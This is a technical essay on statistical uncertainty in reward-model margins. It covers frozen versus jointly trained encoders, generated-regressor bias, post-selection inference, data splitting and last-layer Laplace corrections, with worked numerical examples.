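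The numerator of the ratio measures how far the new margin moves, and the denominator measures how much the fit to the training comparisons worsens. The variance is large if some change to the network moves the margin a lot but barely affects the fit. Freezing the encoder rules out every change in which the encoder and the head compensate for each other on the training data.

Take a model with one head weight and one encoder parameter. The information is 100 for the head weight and 50 for the encoder parameter, with a cross term of 60. For a new pair whose embedding difference is 1 whatever the value of η, the fixed-feature standard error is √(1/100) = 0.10. The full one is

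√(1/(100 − 60²/50)) = √(1/28) ≈ 0.19.

The nominal 95% interval, ±1.96 × 0.10, then extends only 1.04 true standard errors to either side, so it covers the true margin about 70% of the time.

Other pairs respond differently to the encoder. The missing variance is (q − 0.6)²/14, where 0.6 = 60/100 and 14 = 50 − 60²/100. Among the compared pairs in the training data, a pair with an embedding difference of 1 typically gains 0.6 in margin when η rises by one unit. The table shows three new pairs, all with an embedding difference of 1.

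| Change in margin per unit of η (q) | Fixed-feature standard error | Full standard error | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 95% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 70% |
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 34% |

When η changes, the first pair's margin shifts the way the training pairs' margins do, so refitting the head to the training data restores it and the fixed-feature interval is right. The last pair's margin shifts the opposite way, so refitting the head makes its error worse. The fixed-feature interval has the same width in all three cases, so it can perform well on held-out pairs from the training distribution and still fail off-distribution.

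Liu, Lu and Sun use the same kind of subtraction as 100 − 60²/50 to correct their intervals for the estimated reliability of annotators, but they do not correct for the encoder. Their convergence theorem also assumes that the cross term between reliability and reward is small, which is plausible because an annotator's age or education has little to do with the prompts. That reasoning does not apply to the cross term between the encoder and the head, because both are fitted to the same labels through the same embedding.

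### When the information matrix has no inverse

Raising the cross term in the example from 60 to 70 increases the full standard error from 0.19 to 0.71. At about 70.7, the matrix becomes singular. The head weight and the encoder parameter can then change together along one direction without affecting the fit, so the comparisons put no limit on the weight.

Large networks are always in this situation. Each comparison adds a matrix of rank one to the information matrix I, so n comparisons can determine at most n directions. If someone fine-tuned all of OPT-1.3B on the roughly 34,000 training comparisons that Liu, Lu and Sun take from PRISM, the data would determine at most about 34,000 of the model's roughly 1.3 billion directions. Liu, Lu and Sun avoid the problem by assuming that the information matrix for their reward head and reliability coefficients is positive definite. This assumption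 is reasonable for a fixed embedding and 38 annotator characteristics, but false for the whole network.

The formula with the maximum still applies. Some flat directions also leave the new pair's margin unchanged, and these are harmless. But if a flat direction changes that margin, the ratio has a positive numerator and a zero denominator, so the variance is infinite. Within this local approximation, two networks can then agree on every training comparison and disagree on the new pair by any amount.

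Software often handles a singular matrix with a pseudo-inverse, which is dangerous here because it ignores the flat directions. In the example with a cross term of 70.7, the pseudo-inverse gives a standard error of 0.067 for a weight that the data don't determine at all. This is even smaller than the fixed-feature standard error of 0.10, so the inequality can't be relied on when the standard error comes from a pseudo-inverse.

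The usual large-sample theory also assumes that the log-likelihood has a single peak and is quadratic near it. A network with flat directions has a ridge instead, so a finite interval requires information beyond the comparisons, such as a prior on the weights or an assumption that a good network stays close to its pretrained starting point. Far from the training data, that choice determines most of the interval's width, as τ does in last-layer Laplace.

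### Margins are comparable across encoders, head weights aren't

Some of the flat directions come from the way the head and the embedding combine. For any invertible matrix A, replacing φ with Aφ and θ with A⁻ᵀθ leaves every reward unchanged:

(A⁻ᵀθ)ᵀ(Aφ) = θᵀφ.

Doubling an entry of the embedding and halving its weight leaves the reward unchanged. More generally, the reward stays the same if we multiply the embedding by any invertible matrix A and adjust the weights to compensate. For an embedding with 2,048 entries, A has about 4.2 million free entries, and we can't use comparisons to determine which version is right. Liu, Lu and Sun have a much smaller ambiguity of this kind, since doubling every annotator's reliability and halving every reward gives the same choice probabilities. They remove it by fixing one part of the reliability function in advance.

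Statisticians who study learned representations have long worked around the same problem. *Beyond Vintage Rotation* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers models in which a few hidden variables explain many observed ones, such as answers to a personality questionnaire. Earlier general methods gave valid inference only up to an unknown rotation of the hidden variables. Researchers usually pick the rotation that makes the weights look simplest. The paper proves that common rules for choosing it can add a bias that is as large as the sampling error and cannot be detected with any amount of data. Its own method recovers the true coordinates and gives intervals as precise as if the hidden variables had been observed.

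Their method needs enough observed variables that each depend on a single hidden one, but a reward model has only one output. Any nonzero head can be rotated to put all its weight on one coordinate, so the rotation that makes the head look simplest carries no information about the embedding's true structure.

An interval for one head weight is thus meaningful only for a particular encoder, and averaging head weights across retrained encoders makes no sense. Margins don't have this problem because they don't depend on A. Their fixed-feature standard errors don't either, since d becomes Ad, H becomes AHAᵀ, and the changes cancel. A last-layer Laplace interval does depend on A, because its prior penalizes every weight equally in whatever coordinates the encoder uses. For example, doubling every entry of the embedding has the same effect on that interval as doubling the prior standard deviation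 τ.

### The width may be right and the center wrong

Economists now use language models and other machine learning tools to turn text into covariates. Battaglia, Christensen, Hansen and Sacher (2025) studied how this affects confidence intervals and reached a different conclusion from Pagan's. In their setting, the ordinary standard error is correct in large samples, but the estimate is biased.

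In their simplest example, wᵢ is the true share of news coverage in month i that concerns policy uncertainty. Researchers estimate it with ŵᵢ, the corresponding share of the Cᵢ articles they observe from that month. They then regress an economic outcome on ŵᵢ to estimate β, the coefficient on wᵢ. Sampling noise makes ŵᵢ vary more than wᵢ, which pulls the estimated coefficient toward zero.

Whether this matters depends on how the bias compares with the standard error. The bias is proportional to the average of 1/Cᵢ, while the standard error shrinks like 1/√n in the number of months. Battaglia and colleagues therefore let the number of articles grow along with n so that √n·E[1/Cᵢ] approaches a constant κ. In this notation, their Proposition 1 is

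√n(β̂ − β) → N(−κβ·E[wᵢ(1 − wᵢ)]/Var(wᵢ), V),

where V is the variance that a regression on the true wᵢ would have. If κ is zero, the bias is negligible and ordinary intervals are valid. If κ is positive, the interval keeps the right width but has the wrong center. If κ grows without limit, coverage falls to zero. With 10,000 observations, κ is 0.5 for 200 articles each and 10 for ten articles each. Increasing n without adding articles raises κ, so a larger dataset can make coverage worse.

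How much coverage a shift costs is easy to compute. If the center is off by one standard error, a 95% interval covers the truth with probability

Φ(1.96 − 1) − Φ(−1.96 − 1) ≈ 0.83,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At two standard errors, coverage is 48%.

Battaglia and colleagues show that a small amount of measurement error in a covariate can sharply reduce the coverage of confidence intervals. They simulated 25,000 observations with a true coefficient of 2 on a binary covariate that a classifier gets wrong 1.2% of the time. If errors in both directions are equally likely, this lowers the average estimate only to about 1.95. But the standard error is about 0.014, so the shift is roughly 3.5 standard errors. The nominal 95% intervals covered the true value about 5% of the time. A correction based on 1,000 human labels brought coverage close to 95%.

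They also applied the correction to about 1.27 million US job postings, in which a classifier had marked the jobs that allow remote work. In a test set, about 1% of postings were false positives and 0.8% were false negatives. The link between remote work and log wages was estimated separately for each occupation, and the correction raised its average size from 0.226 to 0.337. Only 17.3% of the uncorrected estimates fell inside the corrected 95% intervals.

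A third application used time diaries of 916 chief executives, with an average of 88 recorded activities each. One statistical model turned each diary into an index of management style, and a second used the index to predict company sales. κ was about 0.44, and the ordinary two-step estimate of 0.40 matched the estimate from fitting both models jointly. When Battaglia and colleagues kept only 10% of the activities, κ rose to 4.26. The two-step estimate fell to 0.21, with an interval that included zero, while the joint estimate was 0.44, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.71.

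Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026), in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels*, state the result for any vector of generated covariates and show that it also limits the bootstrap. Resampling the outcomes together with the generated covariates doesn't reproduce the bias, because it treats the generated covariates as error-free. Adding artificial errors to the generated labels reproduces the variance but generally not the bias. The bootstrap works if it simulates true and generated labels together, with error rates estimated from a sample in which both are known. Similarly, if a developer bootstraps a reward model by retraining it from the same pretrained network, the spread of the retrained models won't reflect the errors they all share.

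### Which diagnosis fits an encoder?

The two diagnoses differ because the errors have different sources. In Pagan's problem, every forecast comes from one estimated regression. If its slope is too high, all the forecasts are off in a related way, but in another sample the slope could be too low. In the policy uncertainty example, each month has its own independent noise, which over many months biases the estimated coefficient toward zero by a predictable amount.

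The encoder's errors come from shared parameters, so Pagan's analysis is the closer match. But developers train an encoder once and then use it for every response. Suppose they train the encoder in the earlier example on separate preference data, which determine η with variance 1/50, and then fit the head on new comparisons. For the pair with q = 0, the variance of the margin is

1/100 + 0.6²/50 = 0.0172,

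and the standard error is 0.13. Averaged over many retrained encoders, the fixed-feature interval covers the true margin about 86% of the time. Now consider only one of these encoders, whose η̂ happens to be one standard error too high. The best weight for this encoder is 0.085 below the true one. The fixed-feature interval has the right width for the head's sampling error, and its center is off by 0.85 standard errors. The same encoder error is extra variance across training runs and a fixed bias within one.

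In the 1990s, Gawande connected the two views in *Generated regressors in linear and nonlinear models* by arguing that economists should treat regressors estimated in separate studies as variables measured with error.

Developers who fit a head to a frozen encoder may only want the best linear reward for that encoder, not the margin that an ideal encoder would give. In that case, the fixed-feature interval, with the sandwich correction where needed, has the right target and needs no adjustment for η. This holds whether the encoder was pretrained on text or trained on separate preference pairs, because the target does not depend on the encoder that other training data would have produced.

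Whether the pull toward zero is an error also depends on the target. Suppose the true amount of detail in responses has variance 1, the encoder measures it with independent error of variance 0.25, and quality rises by 1 per unit of true detail. In a linear regression, the fitted weight approaches 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. This is 20% too low as an estimate of how much quality rises with true detail. But it is the correct weight for scoring responses from the encoder's measurements, because responses measured at 2 units above average have, on average, only 1.6 extra units of true detail. The weight stays correct only while the error stays the same. If the encoder measures a new kind of response with error variance 1, the best weight falls to 0.5. A head frozen at 0.8 would then overrate the responses that look most detailed, and a narrow interval around 0.8 would not show this.

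If the target is instead the true margin or a margin common to all retrained encoders, an encoder trained on separate data requires the extra term in Murphy and Topel's formula. More encoder data makes the term smaller. In the example, ten times as much information about η would raise coverage from 86% to 94%. The 26 million preference pairs used to train Skywork-Reward-V2 may not make the term negligible, because the network has far more parameters than the regressions that economists had in mind. No number of pairs removes the errors that all encoders of the same type share.

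Gao (2026), in *AI/ML Generated Regressors*, describes work by Rambachan and colleagues on measuring the effects of aid programs from satellite images. They use sample splitting, training a network on one part of the data and doing the inference on another. Their intervals are valid as long as the learned representation converges to some limit related to the outcome, even if it isn't the best representation or the true one. This works because the program's effect is the same number whichever representation they use, so a poor one only makes the interval wider. The best linear reward, however, changes with the representation, so sample splitting gives a valid interval for the chosen encoder's target but doesn't bring that target any closer to the true reward.

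The bias correction of Battaglia and colleagues is harder to apply to embeddings. They can check a classifier against human labels because a job posting either offers remote work or doesn't, but an embedding has no true value to check against, since infinitely many versions of it are equivalent. *Can Respondent-Level AI Measures Recover Individual and Group-Level Associations?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI scores for job characteristics such as computer use. It treats both the score and the survey answer as imperfect indicators of a concept, so the problem is more about validating a measure than correcting a standard error.

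Newer corrections reduce the need for validation data but don't remove this obstacle. *Performing Valid Inference with AI/ML-Generated Covariates* (Christensen and Hansen, 2026) describes methods for cases without extensive validation samples. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) uses several measurements of the same variable without assuming the exact form of their errors. Developers could try this with the scores of two reward models, since scores can be compared even when embeddings can't. However, the errors cancel only if they are largely unrelated, and two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model probably share many of them.

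Research on consumer demand may offer the most useful template, since buyers choose among products much as annotators choose among responses. In *From Unstructured Data to Demand Counterfactuals*, Christensen and Compiani (2026) study demand models that describe products by embeddings. They find that imperfect embeddings bias the predicted switching between products and invalidate the usual inference, and they derive corrections that also work with fine-tuned models. They also test the predictions against a known answer. The equivalent for reward models would be to validate margins or preference probabilities, which are observable at least in principle, rather than the embedding's coordinates.

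Joint training, the usual practice, fits neither framework well. The full-network formula gᵀI⁻¹g is the right starting point, but the matrix I is singular, so the result depends on what replaces its inverse. The bias formula that Christensen and colleagues state requires the error in the covariates to be essentially uncorrelated with the noise in the outcomes. This can hold in a wage regression if the classifier that produced the covariates was trained without wage data. It generally fails when the encoder and head are trained on the same preference labels, because the embedding then includes any label noise the encoder has fitted.

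## What changes when the same preference data shaped the embedding?

Developers who train an encoder and compute a confidence interval from the same comparisons use every label twice, first to find features that predict preferences and then to judge how well those features work. Statisticians study this double use as post-selection inference. Most of their results concern an analyst who picks a few covariates from a list, a simpler problem than training a network.

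### The best of 20 useless features

Suppose a developer measures 20 features of each response, such as the number of commas, and none of them affects annotators' choices. If the features are independent, each has a 5% chance of looking significant at the 5% level. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If a developer keeps the feature with the strongest apparent effect and reports its ordinary 95% interval, that interval will therefore exclude the true weight, which is zero, 64% of the time. With 100 features, it will exclude the true weight more than 99% of the time.

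The ordinary formula is correct for each feature taken alone, but it fails for the reported feature because the developer picked one with an unusually large error. In their 2022 review *Post-Selection Inference*, Kuchibhotla, Kolassa and Kuffner recall that the statistician Leo Breiman called this problem a "quiet scandal" in 1992.

One remedy is to widen all 20 intervals until they are all correct at once 95% of the time, which takes a multiplier of 3.02 instead of 1.96. The reported interval is then valid however the developer picked it. Another remedy is to pick the feature with one half of the data and compute the interval from the other half, where the selection doesn't bias the chosen feature's estimate.

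### Why analysts can't just compute the right distribution

A more direct approach would be to work out the estimate's distribution after selection and base the interval on it. Leeb and Pötscher (2005), in *Model Selection and Inference*, discuss an impossibility result that rules this out.

Suppose an analyst fits a linear regression on two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, where the noise also has variance 1. The analyst drops the second feature if its weight isn't significant, then reports the ordinary 95% confidence interval for the first weight. If the second feature's true weight is zero, the interval covers the true first weight about 93% of the time. But if the second weight is 3.3/√n, where n is the number of observations, the test drops the feature about half the time. Dropping it shifts part of its effect into the estimate of the first weight, so overall coverage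 falls to about 61%.

The data can't reliably show which case applies. The correct distribution depends on √n times the second weight, and the standard error in estimating that product is about 1.7 at every sample size. An estimate of the distribution can be accurate in the limit for each fixed weight, but at any sample size it is badly off for some weights. Leeb and Pötscher also reject the belief that selection is harmless in large samples if the probability of selecting the correct model approaches one.

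Kuchibhotla and colleagues explain why valid intervals still exist. The impossibility result concerns weights in the full model, which contains both features. Intervals with guaranteed coverage are available if the target is instead the best weight within whichever model the analyst selected. For a reward model, that easier target is the best linear reward for whichever encoder training produced.

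### Covering every candidate or only the winner

Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, generalize the idea of widening all the intervals. They choose a multiplier K large enough that, with 95% probability, the intervals for all covariates in all candidate models are correct at the same time. The analyst can then select a model by any method, including looking at plots and changing their mind. None of the models has to be true, because each interval is for the best linear weight in its own model. Kuchibhotla and colleagues apply the method to 13 covariates for Boston house prices, where the possible models contain 53,248 weights in total and K is 3.59.

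The analyst must fix the list of candidates before seeing the outcomes. Berk and colleagues also assume normal errors with equal variance, which preference labels don't have, but newer bootstrap versions avoid this assumption. The intervals are wider because they must hold however the analyst selects from the list. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) shows that post-selection inference is equivalent to making all the intervals correct simultaneously.

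This method suits a reward-model developer who tries several frozen encoders on the same comparisons and keeps the most accurate. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate among the candidates, raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 2.58 for five encoders and 3.02 for 20. This makes the interval for a new pair's margin about 1.3 times as wide for five encoders and 1.5 times as wide for 20.

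Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, correct only for the selection that actually took place. The lasso is a regression method that selects covariates by setting many of the weights to exactly zero. They prove that the outcomes leading to a given set of covariates and signs form a polyhedron, a region bounded by flat surfaces. If the errors are normal with known variance and the covariates are fixed, then given that the outcomes fall in this region, an estimated weight follows a normal distribution with its ends cut off. The quantiles of that truncated distribution give an exact interval.

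Suppose an analyst has one feature and reports its weight only if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. For an estimate of 4 standard errors, the ordinary interval runs from 2.0 to 6.0 and the conditional one from 1.7 to 6.0. For an estimate of 2.1, the ordinary interval runs from 0.1 to 4.1 and the conditional one from −24 to 3.4. An estimate of 2.1 hardly rules out very low weights, because even if the true weight were far below the cutoff, the few estimates that passed would land just above it. Kuchibhotla and colleagues report that such intervals can be infinitely wide. In their housing example, two of the 13 intervals after stepwise selection have an infinite endpoint.

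### From a list to gradient descent

Training an encoder creates new features instead of picking from existing ones, so it can fit more noise. Among 100 independent useless features, the largest weight is typically about 2.7 standard errors from zero. But if training combines all 100 into the one new feature that fits the labels best, its weight will be about 10 standard errors from zero. With m features, these distances grow roughly like √(2 log m) and √m. Berk and colleagues find the same two rates as the lower and upper limits for their multiplier.

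The upper limit comes from Henry Scheffé's method, which covers every linear function of the outcomes at once. In a linear regression with normal errors, it therefore covers any margin from any encoder that training could produce. Its multiplier for n comparisons is about √n. For the roughly 34,000 PRISM training comparisons that Liu, Lu and Sun used, the multiplier would be about 186, making the interval 95 times as wide as the ordinary one. More data doesn't narrow the interval, because the multiplier grows as fast as the standard error shrinks.

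Brief fine-tuning from a pretrained network probably reaches far fewer encoders than this bound allows for. But to justify a smaller multiplier, the developer would have to describe the reachable encoders before seeing the labels. Those encoders don't form a finite list, and no simpler set obviously contains them all.

Conditioning on the selection can work for the lasso because the lasso selects the same covariates from many different datasets, so the outcomes can still vary once the selection is fixed. But if the random seed is fixed, changing even one label will almost always change a trained encoder slightly. Conditioning on the exact encoder therefore fixes all the labels and leaves no randomness on which to base an interval.

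The truncated-normal method can still work for a trained network if the weights are fixed and the randomness is in the input. A network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, divides its input space into polyhedra and is linear on each. If such a network selects a region of a noisy image to test, the images that lead to this choice typically form a union of polyhedra, as in the lasso. In a reward model, the labels determined the weights through thousands of nonlinear updates, so the sets of labels that lead to a given choice are not polyhedra.

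### Margins on the training pairs are too large

Training the encoder on the same labels shifts the interval's center as well as changing its width. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of annotators would prefer one response. While training on 10,000 comparisons, the encoder memorizes the outcomes and creates a feature that is one unit larger for whichever response won. Putting more weight on this feature keeps raising the likelihood, so the head's weight grows until weight decay stops it at, say, 4. The reward model then assigns a probability of 98% to every choice in the training data.

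The encoder has not memorized any outcomes for new pairs. At best, the feature is one unit larger for the response that most annotators prefer, and the best weight is then log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. But the ordinary 95% interval from the training data is 4 ± 0.15. The sandwich interval is even narrower, 4 ± 0.02, because memorization made the prediction errors tiny.

Real training is usually less extreme. Developers often make only one pass through the comparisons, which limits memorization, although the encoder still depends on the labels. A simple check is whether the model is as well calibrated on held-out pairs as on training pairs.

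### Fine-tune on one half, fit the head on the other

Data splitting avoids these problems because it works for any selection rule, including gradient descent. For a reward model, it has four steps:

1. Divide the comparisons into two random halves, keeping all comparisons from the same annotator or for the same prompt together.
2. Fine-tune the encoder on the first half with a temporary head, and make all decisions about learning rates and stopping there.
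3. Freeze the encoder, discard the temporary head and fit a new one to the second half by logistic regression.
4. Compute the interval from the second half, with the sandwich variance.

The labels in the second half are independent of the encoder, so the formulas for a frozen encoder apply. The grouping in the first step matters because, as Kuchibhotla and colleagues warn, splitting is invalid for dependent data. If an annotator ranked three responses and the resulting pairs ended up in different halves, the encoder would already have learned from part of that ranking. Developers could still use the texts in the second half, for example to decide how to compress the embedding, as long as they ignore the labels. Berk and colleagues point out that selection without the outcomes is harmless when the covariates are fixed.

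As with any frozen encoder, the interval covers a margin under that encoder's best linear reward rather than the true reward margin. It also leaves out the variation between encoders. Splitting the comparisons doesn't correct for the additional selection that comes from choosing responses for their high scores.

Fitting the head to half the data makes the interval about √2 ≈ 1.4 times as wide as fitting it to all the data. Liu, Lu and Sun didn't need to split their data because their encoder was frozen, but widening their interval for the two Bloody Mary recipes by this factor would change it from [0.384, 2.708] to [−0.10, 3.19]. That interval includes zero, so the significant win would become a tie. Reserving 80% of the comparisons for the head makes the interval only 1.12 times as wide but leaves 20% for the encoder, and the reverse split makes it 2.24 times as wide.

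*Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (Rinaldo, Wasserman and colleagues, 2016) describes sample splitting as a trade-off between inference and prediction, because a model chosen with less data may predict less well. The interval applies to the encoder trained on half the data. If developers retrain the encoder on all the comparisons before releasing it, the interval no longer applies, because the retrained encoder has a different best linear reward.

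A second limitation is the size of the embedding. Rinaldo and colleagues do not assume that the linear model is true, but their coverage guarantee for regression weights requires the number of features to grow more slowly than n^(1/5), where n is the sample size. Half of the PRISM training data is about 17,000 comparisons, whose fifth root is about 7, while the embedding has 2,048 entries. They study least squares and don't know whether their bounds are sharp, so this mismatch doesn't prove that the interval fails. Still, splitting the data cuts the number of comparisons per weight from an already low 17 to about eight.

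Developers could instead use the score from the first half as the only feature and estimate a single weight on the second half. The large-sample approximation is then much safer, but the interval covers only the best rescaling of a fixed score. If that score ranks two responses in the wrong order, a positive weight can't correct the order.

Swapping the halves and averaging the two estimated margins would use all the comparisons, but the two encoders have different best linear rewards, so the average would estimate a mix of two different margins. Its standard error is also hard to derive, because each half trains one encoder and fits the other encoder's head. Trying many random splits and reporting the most favorable interval would bring back the best-of-20 problem.

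Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, propose conditioning on the selection as a more powerful alternative to data splitting. It is more powerful because it uses information that remains in the selection data after conditioning. If nearly every set of labels gives a different encoder, conditioning on the encoder leaves no such information, so data splitting is no less powerful.

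### Encoders trained on public preference collections

Many developers start from an encoder that someone else has already trained on preferences, such as Skywork-Reward-V2. If a developer fits a new head to a public dataset, the encoder may already have been trained on some of the same comparisons, which would make the two halves of the data less separate than they look.

The memorization example shows how much overlap matters. Suppose a developer fits the memorized feature's weight to 10,000 comparisons, some of which the encoder saw in training. The response with the larger feature value won every comparison the encoder saw, but it wins 70% of the others, so the correct weight for new pairs is still 0.85.

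| Share of comparisons the encoder had seen | Typical fitted weight | Error in standard errors | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 | 0 | 95% |
| 1% | 0.86 | 0.7 | 90% |
| 3% | 0.89 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.99 | 6.5 | Near 0% |

With 100,000 comparisons, even a 1% overlap would reduce coverage to about 46%, because more data shrinks the standard error but not the bias. These numbers are for perfect memorization, where the favored response won every comparison the encoder had seen. If it had won 75% of them, a 10% overlap in a dataset of 10,000 would reduce coverage to about 81%, and a 1% overlap would barely reduce it.

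A test set from the same public collection may not reveal the problem. If 10% of the test pairs were also in the encoder's training data, the favored response would win 73% of the test comparisons, just as it did in the data used to fit the head. The model would predict 73% and look calibrated, although the right figure for new pairs is 70%.

If the encoder's training data are public, developers can search them for exact and near duplicates. Otherwise, it is safer to collect new comparisons after the encoder's release. Both the response pairs and the labels should be new. If new annotators judged only pairs that the encoder had memorized, they would agree with the memorized winner 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The fitted weight would then be about 0.32, which is too low for new pairs.

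## How much uncertainty does a last-layer Laplace interval leave out?

Researchers can include uncertainty about the encoder by extending the Laplace posterior from the reward head to the whole network, or to the small set of weights that many developers fine-tune. The prior keeps the variance finite where the frequentist formula does not give a finite one. How much the interval widens depends on the pair of responses and on the approximations that make the computation feasible.

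### The same formula with more weights

Near the trained weights, a small change to the network changes a margin by roughly the gradient times the change. The Laplace approximation therefore treats the network as linear in its weights, and the gradient g takes the place of the embedding difference. If G is the information matrix for the weights that get a posterior, the standard error of a margin is

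√(gᵀ(G + I/τ²)⁻¹g).

For the reward head, the gradient is the embedding difference itself, so the last-layer formula returns.

A middle option uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that trains relatively few weights. Developers freeze the pretrained weights and train adapters. Each adapter is the product of two thin matrices and is added to one pretrained weight matrix. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 32,768 weights to train, instead of 4.2 million. The table uses OPT-1.3B with rank-8 adapters on two matrices in each of its 24 layers.

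| Weights with a posterior | Features of a pair | Number of features | Entries in the exact matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward head | Embedding difference | 2,048 | 4.2 million |
| Adapters | Gradient for the adapter weights | 1.6 million | 2.5 trillion |
| Whole network | Gradient for every weight | 1.3 billion | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |

An equivalent formula for the whole network uses a matrix with only one row and column per comparison. For the 34,000 PRISM training comparisons, this matrix has a manageable 1.2 billion entries, but computing them requires a full gradient for every comparison. Storing these gradients at two bytes per entry would take about 88 terabytes. Practitioners usually approximate each layer's part of the large matrix in the original formula by a product of two small matrices, and treat the layers as independent.

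That shortcut can leave out much of the uncertainty they wanted to add. The earlier model has one head weight with information 100 and one encoder parameter with information 50, and their cross term is 60. The table shows the standard error under this model, with an added prior of τ = 1, for three pairs with an embedding difference of 1.

| Change in margin per unit of the encoder parameter (q) | Head only | Both, treated as independent | Both, with the cross term |
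|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

For the last pair, the shortcut recovers less than a quarter of the missing standard error.

### A correction at last-layer cost

In *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) look for a correction that needs no more computation than the last-layer method. They split the gradient into a last-layer part φ, which is the embedding with a constant appended, and a much longer part for all the earlier layers. They then use least squares on the training data to find the matrix A for which Aφ best predicts the earlier-layer part. Replacing that part with its prediction turns the full gradient into Bφ, where B stacks A on top of the identity matrix.

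With a unit prior and H as the last-layer information, the posterior variance becomes

φᵀ(H + (BᵀB)⁻¹)⁻¹φ, where BᵀB = I + AᵀA.

The ordinary last-layer formula has I in place of (BᵀB)⁻¹. Since AᵀA can only add to the identity matrix, (BᵀB)⁻¹ is never larger than I, and the variance is never smaller than the last-layer variance (their Theorem 3.3). Like last-layer Laplace, the computation inverts a matrix with one row per embedding entry. They also prove that a random subsample of the training data gives a good approximation.

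The formula also implies an upper limit on the corrected variance that is not part of the theorem. The correction only widens the prior in some directions, so however large A is, the corrected variance cannot exceed φᵀH⁻¹φ, the fixed-feature variance with no prior. As shown earlier, that variance is too small when the encoder is uncertain.

In the example, A is 60/100 = 0.6, so the method predicts q = 0.6 for every pair with an embedding difference of 1. The standard error rises from 0.0995 to 0.0996 for all three pairs, but it should be 0.42 for the last one. The interval leaves out the most uncertainty for pairs whose earlier-layer gradients differ from those predicted from the embedding, and the projection discards this difference.

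The correction matters more where comparisons are scarce. Suppose the data contain 0.01 units of information about a coordinate and BᵀB is 4 for that coordinate. The correction then doubles the standard error for a one-unit difference from about 1 to 2. With 4 units of information, it would raise the standard error only from 0.45 to 0.49.

### Better scores, but no coverage test

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues found consistent gains over an uncorrected last layer. On five small regression datasets, they measured the negative log-likelihood, which penalizes both prediction errors and uncertainty estimates that are too large or too small. With the correction, it fell from 3.39 to 3.10 for concrete strength and from 0.92 to 0.75 for building energy use, but only from 1.03 to 1.00 for wine quality.

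In the wheel bandit, a program repeatedly chooses among five actions, and the best ones give high rewards only in small regions. A program that underestimates its uncertainty stops exploring before it finds those regions. The correction reduced regret, the reward lost compared with the best choices, from 1.20 to 0.48 in the easiest version and from 55.8 to 21.8 in the hardest.

They also trained a model on red wines and tested whether it was more uncertain about white wines. The probability that a random white wine received a higher uncertainty than a random red one rose from 0.88 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. For a classifier trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the same measure rose from 0.88 to 0.91 on pictures of house numbers and from 0.62 to 0.65 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar to the training set. Average calibration error on familiar images fell from 0.046 to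 0.029, but dropout, which randomly switches off units, had a lower error of 0.013.

Encoder uncertainty may not explain all of these gains. *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (Harrison, Willes and Snoek, 2024) had already reported a regret of 0.46 in the easiest bandit and 24.4 in the hardest with a posterior over the head alone, learned during training instead of computed afterward. The same method scored 0.95 on the wine test. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a better-sized last-layer posterior.

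A wider posterior does not guarantee nominal coverage. Theorem 3.3 compares two variances, and both can be far too small. If the true standard error is 0.44 and a correction raises the reported one from 0.10 to 0.15, coverage of a nominal 95% interval rises from 34% to only about 50%. None of these experiments measured how often an interval contained a known true value, and none used a language model or a reward model.

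### Two responses with the same embedding

Suppose two answers about a drug are equally polite and detailed, but only one gives the correct dose, and the encoder maps both to the same embedding. The embedding difference is then zero, so every last-layer method gives a margin of 0 with a standard error of 0, regardless of the prior or the number of comparisons. The correction by Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues doesn't help, because its variance also depends on the response only through the embedding.

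A posterior over the whole network can help with this problem, known as embedding collapse. Let a be the accuracy of an answer and b its politeness, and let the embedding be the single number η₁a + η₂b. Training ends with η₁ = 0 and η₂ = 1, so accuracy has no effect. If the head weight is 1 and two answers differ only by one unit of accuracy, the derivative of their margin with respect to η₁ is 1. If no training pair differed in accuracy, the standard error of the margin equals the prior standard deviation of η₁. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.2. The prior determines its width, but the interval no longer implies that the two answers certainly have equal rewards.

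Another approach is to prevent the collapse. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes encoders that approximately preserve distances, so that inputs far from the training data also have embeddings far from it. One of these, SNGP, had a calibration error of 0.030 on CIFAR-100 in Harrison and colleagues' experiments, compared with 0.107 for an ordinary network. Choosing the distance measure is difficult for text, because adding "not" to a medical answer barely changes the wording but can reverse the advice.

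### A prior that depends on the encoder's units

Doubling the whole embedding acts like doubling τ. Tuning τ to maximize the probability of the training data cancels this effect, because the best τ is then half as large. However, this tuning can't correct for rescaling the embedding only along a direction in which the training pairs never vary.

Suppose the two responses in each training comparison never differed in their use of tables. Multiplying the table coordinate by ten then changes no training margin, so it affects neither the likelihood nor the best τ. But for a new pair where only one response has a table, the interval becomes ten times as wide, going from ±2 to ±20 if τ = 1. No statistic computed from the training comparisons can be used to determine which scale is right. Standardizing the coordinates doesn't help either, because the training differences in the table coordinate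 have zero variance.

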